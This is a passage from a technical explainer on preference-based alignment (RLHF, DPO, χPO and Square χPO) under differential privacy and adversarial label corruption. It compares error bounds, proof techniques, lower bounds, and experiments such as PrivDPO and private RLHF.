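A collector therefore cannot use these bounds to certify a model or to decide how much corruption is tolerable. A floor of 6.6 on a scale that ends at 2 means only that the theorem cannot rule out a bad policy, not that the policy will be bad. The bounds also cannot rank DPO against RLHF on a particular dataset, because the two methods' bounds have different constants and coverage factors.

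They are more useful for showing how the possible damage scales. Reducing the share of labels an adversary controls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent halves the general floor, but collecting four times as many labels does not change it. Raising ε lowers the floor in the privacy-first order but not in the corruption-first order. The floor goes to zero as α does, so a small enough amount of tampering cannot ruin the policy, provided the linear assumptions hold and the data cover the comparison policy.

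In a plain-language summary of the paper, Zhou and colleagues write that learning is much harder when the data are privatized before they are tampered with. The evidence for this comes from lower bounds for simpler problems, such as estimating a percentage. Comparing the two upper bounds is not enough, since the true error in the privacy-first order might be far below its bound. For uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues outline how to extend the argument from offline bandits and conjecture that the factor c(ε) is unavoidable.

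The dependence on √α is less settled, because the cited lower bound, which comes from offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards, is only of order α. The attack on detailed answers shows why corruption might harm the policy less than the parameter estimate. The attack leads the learner to avoid detailed answers, but a comparison policy with κ = 2 can give them at most about 4 per cent of the time. The learner therefore misses their advantage on at most about 4 per cent of prompts, however badly it misjudges them.

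### What the learner has to know

The estimator needs only ε, and greedy RLHF and DPO need nothing more, so their guarantees automatically match whatever corruption occurred.

Pessimistic RLHF also needs the confidence radius Γ, which is the right-hand side of the theorem's bound. It contains the reward bound and the unspecified constant C as well as α and the factor for the order. If the learner sets Γ too small, the guarantee can fail, and the failure may not be visible in the data.

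If it is unknown whether privacy noise or corruption came first, the privacy-first radius is the safe choice. If corruption came first, using this radius raises the floor in the guarantee by less than the full factor c(ε). The gap depends on the sum of two distances, from θ̂ to the true parameter and from θ̂ to the worst parameter in the set, and the larger radius increases only the second. At ε = 0.5, the floor is about 2.5 times what it would be if the order were known, rather than 4.1 times.

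### Comparison with earlier guarantees

The closest earlier work on corrupted preferences is *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024). Their problem has no privacy noise but is harder in two other ways. The adversary may change the features of the compared items as well as the labels, and the items are sequences of decisions over H steps, where each action affects what comes next. They call their model Huber contamination, but their adversary inspects the data before choosing what to change, so it corresponds to the strong adversary here.

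Their reward estimator uses trimmed likelihood, alternating between finding the fraction 1 − α of comparisons that the current model fits best and refitting the model to them. To cope with corrupted features, it first rescales the features with a robust estimate of their covariance and filters out suspicious points. Deciding how much to trim requires knowing α, or at least a bound on it. The estimator of Zhou and colleagues is simpler and does not need α, but its guarantee covers only corrupted labels.

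The corruption terms in the two sets of results compare as follows, leaving out dimensions, horizons and constants.

| Coverage assumption | Mandal and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues, without privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | slightly more than α | α |
| Bounded relative condition number | α^(1/4) | √α |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √α | not studied |

At α = 1 per cent, α^(1/4) is 0.32 and √α is 0.1. The difference comes from planning, because the reward model's error in Mandal and colleagues' bound is already of order √α. Their algorithm searches for a pessimistic reward using a separate robust reinforcement-learning method, which returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, with an error of order √α. Constructing gradients from these estimates introduces another square root, which gives α^(1/4). When they designed a planning method that also returns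 approximate gradients, they recovered √α, though under a different coverage assumption. Zhou and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they study a single-step problem in which the adversary does not corrupt the features and the learner can compute each policy's estimated value directly.

Under uniform coverage, Mandal and colleagues' bound multiplies α by exp(√ln(1/(2δα))). This factor is about 14 for α = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, so the difference between "slightly more than α" and α can matter at realistic corruption levels.

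Zhou and colleagues also found a gap in the proof for this case. The original theorem had no factor 1/γ, and they traced the omission to a reversed inequality. The proof needed a lower bound on the curvature of the log loss but used 1/4, which is the upper bound. A revision by Mandal and colleagues dated 1 July 2026 corrects this by using e^(−2L)/4, where L bounds the length of the features, and the theorem now contains a factor e^(2L). The revision's results under weaker coverage contain a similar factor, a bound on the slope of the inverse sigmoid. For leads of up to B, this bound is exactly 1/γ.

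The earlier benchmark for DPO was Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis of rDPO. Their bound on the gap has no bias floor because they allow only random flips at a known rate. In the general case, the bound contains a term of order (d/n)^(1/4), while Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of √(d/n) for the same estimator. With d = 10 features and n = 10,000 labels, these expressions equal about 0.18 and 0.03. Halving the error takes 16 times as many labels at the slower rate and 4 times as many at the faster one.

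The slower rate came from how the proof compared the sample covariance with the population covariance. Chowdhury and colleagues bounded the absolute difference between the two matrices, which is of order √(d/n). λ had to be equally large to absorb this difference, so the term B√λ shrank only as (d/n)^(1/4). Zhou and colleagues used a relative bound, under which the two matrices agree to within a constant factor once λ is of order d/n. Chowdhury and colleagues had already obtained the faster rate when the sample covariance matrix is invertible, which requires the collected pairs to vary in every direction. Zhou and colleagues extended it to datasets that don't vary in some directions.

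Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to go beyond linear models by bounding the parameter error of rDPO for neural policies whose outputs vary smoothly with their parameters. However, the bound contains a term proportional to the square root of the network's curvature. This term does not shrink as n grows, even with uncorrupted labels and no added noise.

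## What can be proved without the linear assumptions?

The linear guarantees rely on a short list of known features. Later theorems replace the features with an arbitrary class Π of policies, such as all the policies one network can represent as its weights vary. They assume that rewards are bounded and that Π contains a suitable policy. Under these assumptions, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty and a square loss has a bias floor of order α if corruption comes before the privacy noise. The floor is of order c(ε)α if corruption comes afterwards. These floors apply to Huber corruption but not to strong corruption.

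### A penalty that measures uncertainty

DPO forms no confidence set, so it cannot be pessimistic in the way that linear RLHF can. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, achieve a similar effect by changing the penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Their method, χPO, relies on the coverage coefficient

C(π) = the average of π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) over answers a drawn from π.

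In the earlier example, the starting model gives plain answers 49.5 per cent of the time, cautious answers 49.5 per cent of the time and detailed answers 1 per cent of the time. C is about 2 for a policy that always gives the cautious answer and 100 for one that always gives the detailed answer.

Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of e on the starting model's answers, ignoring any constant that comparisons cannot reveal. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on the answers of another policy π is at most e√C(π). A penalty that grows with C, such as the χ² divergence (C − 1)/2, is therefore larger for policies whose estimated rewards are less certain. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimated reward minus β times this divergence, and let π† be any comparison policy.

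1. The estimated reward of π̂ exceeds its true reward by at most e√C(π̂). This is never more than βC(π̂)/2 + e²/(2β).
2. The penalty on π̂ cancels the part that contains C(π̂), so only e²/(2β) remains.
3. The reward model may undervalue π† by e√C(π†), and the penalty on π† adds βC(π†)/2. The gap is therefore at most e√C(π†) + βC(π†)/2 + e²/(2β).

With β = e/√C(π†), the gap is at most 2e√C(π†). The bound therefore requires only single-policy coverage, that of the comparison policy.

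The KL penalty is too weak for this argument. If a policy gives some answer 10 per cent of the time and the starting model gives it once in a million, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, but C is about 10,000. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.11 from the policy's reward, while the χ² penalty subtracts 500.

### One extra term in DPO

Huang and colleagues build the new penalty into DPO by changing one function. DPO represents the reward as β log z plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, where z = π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x). χPO uses βφ(z) instead, with

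φ(z) = z + log z.

χPO penalises both the χ² divergence, which produces the added z, and the KL divergence, which produces the logarithm. The logarithm is necessary because the best policy under a pure χ² penalty can give some answers zero probability, and the formula linking rewards to policies then fails. The logarithm can have any positive weight without changing the guarantee.

For large z, φ grows much faster than the logarithm, so a large increase in an answer's probability requires a much larger estimated reward. Suppose detailed answers win the few comparisons in which they appear, and the learner wrongly estimates that their reward is 1 higher than that of other answers. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives detailed answers 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent under χPO's penalty.

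Raising β to 0.45 would give DPO the same restraint, but would also weaken its response to well-supported differences. If the true reward for cautious answers were 1 higher than for plain ones, DPO at β = 0.45 would choose the cautious answers only 90 per cent of the time, while χPO at β = 0.1 would choose them more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues give a more general example in which every β makes DPO either too conservative or too prone to exploit errors in the estimated reward.

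### Adding privacy noise and corruption

χPO still uses the log loss. In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with the debiased square loss and proved the first guarantees for general policy classes under both privacy noise and Huber corruption. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Both answers in each comparison come from π_ref.
- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
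- Π contains the best policy under the combined KL and χ² penalty.
- For every policy in Π, the rewards implied by βφ(z) differ by at most V between two answers to the same prompt.

The method also clips each implied reward difference to between −2R and 2R before applying the sigmoid. This keeps V, which can be much larger than R, out of the exponential factor that the flat ends of the sigmoid introduce. With a suitable β, the gap to a comparison policy π† is then at most of order

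K · [c(ε)√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + F], where K = e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C(π†).

In the original theorem, the floor F was √α when corruption came before the privacy noise and √(c(ε)α) when it came after. Without corruption, the gap shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows, whereas the earlier rDPO bound for neural policies had a term that did not shrink.

In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng and colleagues kept the algorithm and the assumptions but found a sharper proof that lowers the floors to α and c(ε)α. The last column of this table lists the values of F at α = 1 per cent and ε = 0.5, with corruption-first listed before privacy-first.

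| Guarantee | Corruption-first | Privacy-first | Example values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear theorem, strong corruption | √α | c(ε)√α | 0.10 and 0.41 |
| Square χPO, original proof | √α | √(c(ε)α) | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| Square χPO, new proof | α | c(ε)α | 0.01 and 0.04 |

The new proof lowers both floors, but it lowers the corruption-first floor more, so the ratio between them increases from √c(ε) to c(ε). It improves the privacy-first floor only if c(ε)α is below 1, but neither bound is useful above that level.

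### Corruption as a shifted target

With the square loss, learning becomes a regression problem. Labels are 1 or −1, and h*(u) is the average true label for comparison u, which equals 2P − 1 if P is the true preference probability. Each policy in Π defines a prediction function h. The learner chooses the policy whose predictions have the smallest total squared distance from the rescaled labels c(ε)z′.

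Without corruption, the rescaled labels average h*. Corruption changes their average to another function f, and the learner fits f without knowing that it differs from h*. The proof of Weng and colleagues has four steps:

1. **Bound the shift in the corruption-first order.** Huber corruption replaces a label with probability α, which changes its average by at most 2α. Randomised response followed by rescaling preserves this average, so f is within 2α of h*.
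2. **Bound the shift in the privacy-first order.** Replacing a randomised label again changes its average by at most 2α, but the learner then multiplies the result by c(ε). Now f is within 2c(ε)α of h*.
3. **Apply a regression bound for a slightly wrong model class.** Π may contain no policy that predicts f exactly, but it contains one that predicts h*, which is close to f. The fitted function's mean squared distance from f is then at most of order c(ε)² log(|Π|/δ)/n plus the square of the shift.
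4. **Return to the true target.** Since f is close to h*, the fitted function is also close to h*, and the squared error gains at most another term of the order of the shift squared.

Taking the square root gives a prediction error with a floor of α or c(ε)α. Undoing the sigmoid and applying the coverage argument converts this error into the gap.

The survey example illustrates the second step. When a Huber adversary overwrote 5 per cent of the labels after privacy noise was applied at ε = 0.5, the estimated share fell from 70 to 58.8 per cent. On the scale from −1 to 1, this is a shift of 0.22, within the proof's limit of 0.41.

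One inequality made the bound in the older proof looser than necessary. With unlimited labels, the mean squared prediction error is at most twice the average of |h − h*| · |f − h*|. Zhou and colleagues in effect replaced |h − h*| with its largest possible value, 2. In the corruption-first order, this gives a squared error of at most 8α, so the error is at most √(8α). But when the squared error is small, |h − h*| is also small on average. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality uses this fact to bound the error by 4α. At α = 1 per cent, the bound on the typical error in P falls from 14 percentage points to 2. The 2025 paper had already predicted that the Huber assumption would allow this improvement.

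### What the sharper floors settle

Under Huber corruption, the extra factor c(ε) for late tampering is now known to be unavoidable. Weng and colleagues derive this from the bandit lower bounds of Zhou and Zhang, and an example with two equally common answers also shows it. At ε = 0.5, an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the reports after the noise is added can make a 52.1 per cent majority for A look the same as an equally large majority for B. The better answer's reward is about 0.08 higher in each case, so any learner loses at least half of this, or 0.04, in one of them. If the tampering comes before the noise, the corresponding loss is 0.01. The proven lower bounds therefore have the right dependence on α and c(ε).

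The factors that multiply them are much less precise. Take rewards between 0 and 1, a comparison policy with C = 2, V = 2 and unlimited labels. Following the constants through the new proof gives a corruption-first floor of about 260α. This is below the largest possible gap of 1 only if α is under 0.4 per cent, a large improvement on the old proof, which required α below about 0.003 per cent. For privacy-first at ε = 0.5, the same calculation requires α below 0.1 per cent. The bounds still cannot certify a real dataset.

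Three features of language models make the guarantees weaker still.

- **The size of Π.** A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so log|Π| could be about 11 billion. With the Reddit dataset's 92,000 labels, the chance-error term would exceed 300 even without privacy noise. This count is crude because many settings give nearly the same policy, but a useful bound would need a far smaller measure of complexity.
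- **Long answers.** C compares the probabilities of whole answers. If a policy makes every token of an answer 10 per cent more likely than the starting model does, the answer becomes almost 14,000 times as likely after 100 tokens. Linear theory can use the structure of the features to obtain better coverage, which Huang and colleagues say their techniques cannot do.
- **Optimisation.** The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy in Π, whereas gradient descent on a neural network may not.

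Weng and colleagues leave stronger adversaries as an open problem for general policy classes. Their proof relies on Huber corruption shifting the target by at most 2α or 2c(ε)α at every comparison. A strong adversary can make all its changes to the few comparisons that involve detailed answers and so shift the target much further there.

The older argument should still work against this adversary if it changes only labels. Each changed label adds at most 8c(ε) to the bound on the total squared error, wherever the adversary places it, so αn changes add at most 8c(ε)αn. Square χPO should therefore have floors of √α and √(c(ε)α) under strong corruption too. This supports the 2025 linear paper's conjecture that a penalty of √c(ε) is achievable in the √α regime, although the argument here uses the square loss instead of the debiased log loss.

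Under strong corruption, a guarantee stated in terms of C cannot avoid this square root. Suppose the starting model gives detailed answers 2.2 per cent of the time, and their reward is either 1 higher or 1 lower than that of all other answers. By changing about 1 per cent of all labels before the noise is added, the adversary can make detailed answers win exactly half their comparisons in both cases, so the learner cannot tell the cases apart. A comparison policy with C = 2 can give detailed answers 17 per cent of the time, so the learner must lose at least 0.08 in one of the cases. If α is 100 times smaller, this loss is only about 11 times smaller.

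The linear theory's relative condition number restricts rare answers more tightly. In this example, a policy with a relative condition number of 2 could give detailed answers only about 9 per cent of the time, and this share is proportional to how often detailed answers appear in the data. It remains an open question whether a better floor is possible under that measure without uniform coverage.

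### Does the learner need to know α?

The Square χPO loss depends on ε but not on α or on whether corruption came before or after the noise. Weng and colleagues describe the method as adaptive in this sense, but their theorem sets β in proportion to the prediction error divided by √C(π†). That error includes the bias floor, so the ideal β depends on α, the order of corruption and noise, and the coverage of the comparison policy.

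If the learner chose β as if there were no corruption, β would shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The bound contains a term proportional to the squared error divided by β. With a fixed bias floor, this term would eventually grow with √n, so more labels would make the guarantee worse. As the penalty disappeared, the policy would be free to exploit errors the adversary introduced.

A rough guess avoids most of this problem. Making β four times too large or too small raises the bound by about two thirds. At ε = 0.5, not knowing the order raises it by about the same amount, because c(ε) is also about four. Not knowing C(π†) can raise it more. Huang and colleagues show that a β chosen without C(π†) gives a bound proportional to C(π†) instead of its square root, so the bound is ten times larger when C(π†) is 100.

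### Faster rates for the penalised objective

All these results measure true reward alone. Wu and colleagues instead subtract the KL penalty, with weight β. For private labels without corruption, their bound on the gap is of order

c(ε)² log N/(βn),

apart from factors for coverage and the range of rewards, where N is the effective number of reward functions in the class. The gap now shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

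The rate is faster because the penalised objective is nearly flat around its best policy. If that policy gives two answers equally often, an error of Δ in their estimated reward difference lowers the objective by only about Δ²/(8β), so halving the error quarters this loss. Privacy still multiplies the number of labels needed by c(ε)², as it does for the reward-only objective.

Converting the faster-rate result back to true reward adds β times the comparison policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The learner can make both terms small only by reducing β as n grows, and the best choice of β restores the 1/√n rate. The faster rate therefore does not mean that the policy earns more reward from the same data. The lower bound of Wu and colleagues also shows that the slower rate applies until n is large enough for the given β. With C = 3, log N = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the faster rate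 begins at about 7,000 labels, ignoring constants.

Weng and colleagues extend the faster rate to corrupted labels, but their printed bound seems to contain a mistake. Its corruption term is of order α²/(βn), which would shrink to zero as the number of labels n grows. Their regression lemma gives a total corruption error of nα², so dividing by n should leave an error of α²/β that more labels don't reduce. If the labels are tampered with after the privacy noise is added, this error should be c(ε)²α²/β.

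Wu and colleagues tested their private reward model on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful-assistant conversations. They trained the policy with PPO and a KL weight of 0.1.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 53.8% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% |
| Private RLHF, ε = 2 | 60.7% |
| DPO without privacy noise | 70.4% |

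The pattern fits the theory's effective sample size, n/c(ε)². At ε = 0.1, the private labels carry about as much information as 97 labels without noise, so the lack of improvement from training is not surprising. The equivalent number is about 2,300 at ε = 0.5 and 22,500 at ε = 2. However, the paper reports no variation between runs, and with 2,313 test examples the gain at ε = 0.5 could be due to chance. The comparison with DPO changes both the method and the privacy level, so it cannot show how much of the difference privacy caused. The experiment also did not vary the number of labels, so it did not test the 1/n rate.

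Weng and colleagues prove the same floors of α and c(ε)α when the learner can collect comparisons of new answers during training. In their result, a measure of how hard the policy class is to explore replaces offline coverage. Wu and colleagues study private, uncorrupted labels with the penalised objective. They prove that the total loss over T rounds grows only logarithmically with T, but their algorithm is impractical for large classes of reward functions.

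### Preferences without a reward function

When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best answer. The usual goal is a minimax winner, a policy whose win rate against its toughest opponent is as high as possible. In a symmetrical cycle of three answers, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. Zhou and colleagues extend Square χPO to this problem. They first fit the probability that one answer beats another, then improve a policy through repeated self-play on unlabelled prompts. Their floors are again √α and √(c(ε)α), apart from coverage and logarithmic factors. Only the first stage uses the labels, and the regression lemma of Weng and colleagues does not require the Bradley-Terry model, so the sharper floors should carry over. The coverage requirement is harder to relax. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage cannot be enough for general preferences, because a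 policy must do well against every opponent, including those whose answers rarely appear in the data.

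## What changes if the trainer adds the privacy noise instead of the annotator?

In the bank example, each customer's phone randomises the preference label before sending it. Under central privacy, the bank instead collects the true labels and adds randomness during training, so that the finished model reveals little about any one label. Customers must therefore trust the bank and its database security, but the bank can usually add much less noise. There is also no file of noisy labels, so an intruder cannot falsify labels after the noise is added.

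### Central privacy for preference data

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training algorithm A satisfies ε-differential privacy in the central model if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained policies,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S].

A weaker version, approximate privacy, adds a small number δ′ to the right-hand side.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which parts of the record may differ. Zhou and colleagues (*Square χPO*) let the prompt, both answers and the label differ, so their guarantee covers a customer's question about a debt as well as the preference. Jiang and colleagues let only the label differ, so their guarantee does not cover the prompt or the answers.

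In the survey example, a trusted collector can protect everyone with much less noise. One person can change the share of n labels that prefers A by at most 1/n, so the collector can compute the exact share and add Laplace noise of scale 1/(εn). For 10,000 labels and ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points, whereas randomised response leaves a standard error of about 2 points. In the earlier example, where false labels lower A's share from 70 to 65 per cent, the collector publishes a figure close to 65 per cent. Because the noise averages zero and is added to the final figure, the collector doesn't need a debiasing step that would multiply the effect of the false labels.

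### A central guarantee for policies

Zhou and colleagues extend this idea to whole policies with the exponential mechanism, a standard method that picks an option at random but favours options with good scores. The score here is the total square loss

L(π) = Σ [2P − 1 − y′]²,

where P is the policy's predicted probability that a₁ wins and y′ is the stored label, written as 1 or −1. The learner draws a policy from the class Π with probability proportional to exp(−εL(π)/8).

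Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 4, so replacing one record changes L(π) by at most 4 and a policy's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the policy's probability. That sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so every probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Replacing only the label can change the loss by just as much in the worst case, so this mechanism also protects the text without extra noise.

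Under the same assumptions as the local theorem, and with a suitable penalty weight, the gap to a comparison policy is at most of order

K · [(1 + 1/√ε) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α]

with probability at least 1 − δ. K is the same coverage factor as before, and α is the level of Huber corruption in the labels. The costs of privacy and corruption add for the following reasons:

1. A policy whose loss exceeds the minimum by t is at most exp(−εt/8) times as likely as the best one. Counting all |Π| policies, the excess loss is at most (8/ε) · log(|Π|/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.
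2. Spread over n records, this excess adds a term of order log(|Π|/δ)/(εn) to the mean squared prediction error. The term does not contain α.
3. Corruption shifts the average label by at most 2α. The learner uses the labels without multiplying them by c(ε), so the shift is the same at every ε. In the original proof it adds a term of order α to the squared error.
4. The square root of a sum is never larger than the sum of the square roots, which gives the separate terms in the theorem.

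Weng and colleagues' sharper argument should also lower the floor from √α to α when the trainer adds the noise, because it requires only a policy that nearly minimises the square loss.

The table compares the models at ε = 0.5, α = 1 per cent and n = 10,000, with 1,000 policies and δ = 5 per cent. It uses the sharper floors and sets K and all other constants to 1.

| Setting | Chance error | Floor | Total |
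|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Local, corruption-first | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Local, privacy-first | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

With the original proof, the central floor would be 0.10. The chance errors are only approximate. Keeping the factor of 8 from the first step would raise the central chance error to about 0.16, and the local theorem also omits constants. The way the errors scale is more reliable. When ε is small, halving it doubles the number of labels needed in the central model and quadruples it in the local model.

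The central bound may also be too pessimistic. For a single percentage, the error from Laplace noise shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn), much faster than the theorem's 1/√(εn). For linear rewards with d features, Zhou and colleagues compare their error term for privacy, √d/√(εn), with the term (d log(1/δ′))^(1/4)/√(εn) from earlier work under approximate privacy. With 4,096 features and δ′ = 0.00001, the earlier term is about four times smaller, but its privacy guarantee is weaker.

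Nobody can run the mechanism on a real language model, because it would have to assign a weight to every policy in the class before sampling one. Zhou and colleagues present it as a benchmark for future practical algorithms.

### Can privacy make a learner robust?

A centrally private learner limits the influence of every record, including false ones. If an adversary corrupts k records, then k single-record changes turn the honest dataset into the corrupted one. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(kε). This property is called group privacy.

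If training on honest data produces a bad policy with probability δ, training on data with k false records does so with probability at most e^(kε)δ. With δ = one in a million and ε = 0.5, 18 false records raise this limit to 0.8 per cent. At ε = 0.1, it takes 90. In a dataset of 10,000, 18 records are only 0.18 per cent. To keep the limit at 1 per cent with 100 false records at ε = 0.5, δ would have to be about 2 × 10⁻²⁴.

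Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turn this argument into a general theorem. A private algorithm with failure probability δ withstands corruption of a fraction of order log(1/δ)/(εn) of its records. Withstanding a fixed percentage therefore requires a failure probability that falls exponentially with n. Running the algorithm repeatedly, the usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable, weakens the privacy guarantee with each run. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that many of the best private methods reach tiny failure probabilities anyway, because their error depends on δ only through its logarithm.

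The central Square χPO guarantee has this form, so it can be extended to αn false records by replacing δ in the theorem for honest data with δe^(−εαn). This adds εαn to the log(1/δ) term and an amount of order (1 + ε)α to the squared prediction error. For ε up to 1, the resulting error floor is again of order √α, provided the penalty weight allows for the larger error. This version covers a strong adversary who rewrites prompts and answers as well as labels, whereas the original theorem covers only Huber corruption of labels.

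No level of privacy removes the floor, because an adversary who acts before the noise is added can hide a difference of α/(1 − α) between two populations.

### From robust estimators to private ones

Dwork and Lei suggested in 2009 that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, treats privacy as itself a form of robustness. A contamination-robust estimator must keep its error small when an adversary changes a fraction of a random sample, whereas a private estimator must keep its output distribution nearly the same when a single record changes in any possible dataset.

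Robustness alone is not enough for privacy, as the median shows. In bell-shaped data, a few false values hardly move the median because many true values lie near the middle. But if 50 people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and 51 answer 10, changing one 10 to a 1 moves the median from 10 to 1. The general reason, according to *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021), is that robustness guarantees make sense only under assumptions about how the data arise, while privacy must hold in the worst case.

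In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022), Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues nevertheless found a general way to build a private estimator from a robust one. They score each possible answer by the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return something close to it. They draw an answer with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score). Changing one record changes each score by at most 1, so the result is private with a guarantee of 2ε. It is also accurate, because moving a robust estimator far from the truth takes many changes, so distant answers have high scores and are unlikely to be drawn. In a survey of 10,000 people where 70 per cent prefer A, an answer of 69 per cent would require 100 changes. At ε = 0.5, that answer is e⁵⁰ times less likely than 70 per cent.

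Privacy and corruption also have separate effects in this work. When Hopkins and colleagues estimate the mean of high-dimensional bell-shaped data, corruption adds an error roughly proportional to the corrupted fraction, while ε affects only the number of samples needed.

Robust and private estimation may be equivalent, but only for sufficiently well-behaved problems. The general construction for turning a robust estimator into a private one can take exponential time, needs a bounded range of answers for pure privacy, and is not always optimal. Polynomial-time versions exist for some important cases, including the mean and covariance of Gaussian data. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the construction to properties of the dataset itself, such as its average, rather than of the population behind it.

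### Why these results do not rescue the local model

Randomised response limits the influence of whatever label enters the randomiser, so group privacy applies to labels that someone falsified before the noise was added. It does not limit the effect of an intruder who overwrites a report after randomisation, because the randomiser's input stays the same. The learner then multiplies the false report by c(ε), as it does the honest ones.

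The bank could also run a centrally private learner on the randomised reports, which would limit the influence of each report. That would not lower the floor of order c(ε)α, because the lower bound holds for every learner, including private ones. Reducing ε lets a central learner withstand more false records at a fixed failure probability, but in the local model it increases the damage done by a report falsified after the noise is added.

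Cheu and colleagues recommend cryptographic methods that let many devices jointly simulate a trusted collector. People could then get the accuracy and robustness of the central model without handing over their raw data.

### Adding the noise during DPO training

The usual way to train a neural network with central privacy is DP-SGD. At each training step, it caps the length of each example's gradient, then adds Gaussian noise to every parameter's update. Jiang and colleagues tried it for DPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, using Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Even at ε = 16, the trained model ranked the two answers correctly in only 55 per cent of test comparisons, against 64 per cent without privacy, and training took six times as long. However, DP-SGD protects the text as well as the label, which is harder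 than protecting the label alone, as the label-only methods do.

Their own method, PrivDPO, uses the fact that a label affects a DPO training step only along one line. Let ψ be the probability that the current model gives to the rejected answer winning. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the preferred answer with weight ψ. PrivDPO replaces this weight with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
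- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

The average weight is still ψ. If the person had preferred the other answer, the same two steps would be possible with their probabilities swapped, so someone who observes the step learns no more than they would from randomised response. The trainer only has to multiply each example's loss by a random number, which ordinary training software can do.

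These are the steps that rDPO, the debiased version of DPO, takes on a randomised label. PrivDPO therefore adds as much noise as a local method and does not obtain the central model's better accuracy. However, it should limit the damage an intruder can do. If someone alters the bank's stored labels before PrivDPO training, the corruption comes before the noise, so each false label shifts the average weight by 1 instead of c(ε). Jiang and colleagues did not test tampered labels, so this advantage is a prediction from the theory. The disadvantage is that the database holds everyone's true preferences. A second pass through the data with fresh noise also doubles ε, whereas a trainer can reuse a label randomised on the phone any number of times without increasing ε.

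In the fine-tuning stage before DPO, Jiang and colleagues train equally on both answers, so this stage makes no use of the true labels.

The table compares PrivDPO with ordinary DPO on randomised labels. It gives the percentage of test comparisons from the Anthropic data that each trained model ranked correctly.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised labels, ε = 0.5 | 54.6 | 58.6 | 59.0 |
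| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
| Randomised labels, ε = 1 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| DPO without privacy | 62.5 | 64.8 | 66.2 |

Most results come from a single run, and preliminary runs varied by about one percentage point, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The advantage was much larger for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at ε = 0.5, where PrivDPO scored 65.2 per cent and randomised labels scored 55.5 per cent. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from the three smaller models at ε = 0.5, it chose PrivDPO over non-private DPO in 40 to 49 per cent of cases. The size of the dataset helps to explain these good results, because about 161,000 comparisons at ε = 0.5 carry roughly as much information as 9,700 comparisons without noise.

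Jiang and colleagues' results are better evidence for debiasing the loss than for central privacy. Their baseline trained on randomised labels without debiasing, and they did not test rDPO, which should perform the same as PrivDPO on average. The experiment therefore does not show that trainers should add the noise themselves.

### Private training on survey answers

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, compared three trainer-side methods on the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion and social norms. They took 94 questions and had a language model reword each one 20 times. The label for each question was the median answer of a group of respondents, and the trained model had to predict it. The three methods were:

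- randomised response applied to the median, with every wrong answer equally likely
- the exponential mechanism, which draws an answer at random and favours those that more respondents gave
- DP-SGD.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the lowest average errors, as fractions of the answer scale, were 0.089 for randomised response at ε = 16, 0.129 for the exponential mechanism at ε = 32 and 0.145 for DP-SGD at ε = 513. The error without privacy was 0.092.

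These figures provide little evidence about useful levels of privacy. At ε = 16, randomised response changes a four-option label about once in three million times, so its best result is effectively non-private. Its small lead over the non-private model probably reflects variation between runs, since each setting was run only once. Qi and colleagues note that even at ε = 9, they would expect fewer than one changed label in their 1,500 training examples.

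The same ε also covers different data in each method. In randomised response it covers the group's median in one training example, and the 20 rewordings repeat that median. In the exponential mechanism it covers one respondent's answer, and in DP-SGD it covers a whole training example. Another disadvantage of the exponential mechanism is that at large ε it picks the most common answer, which can be far from the median.

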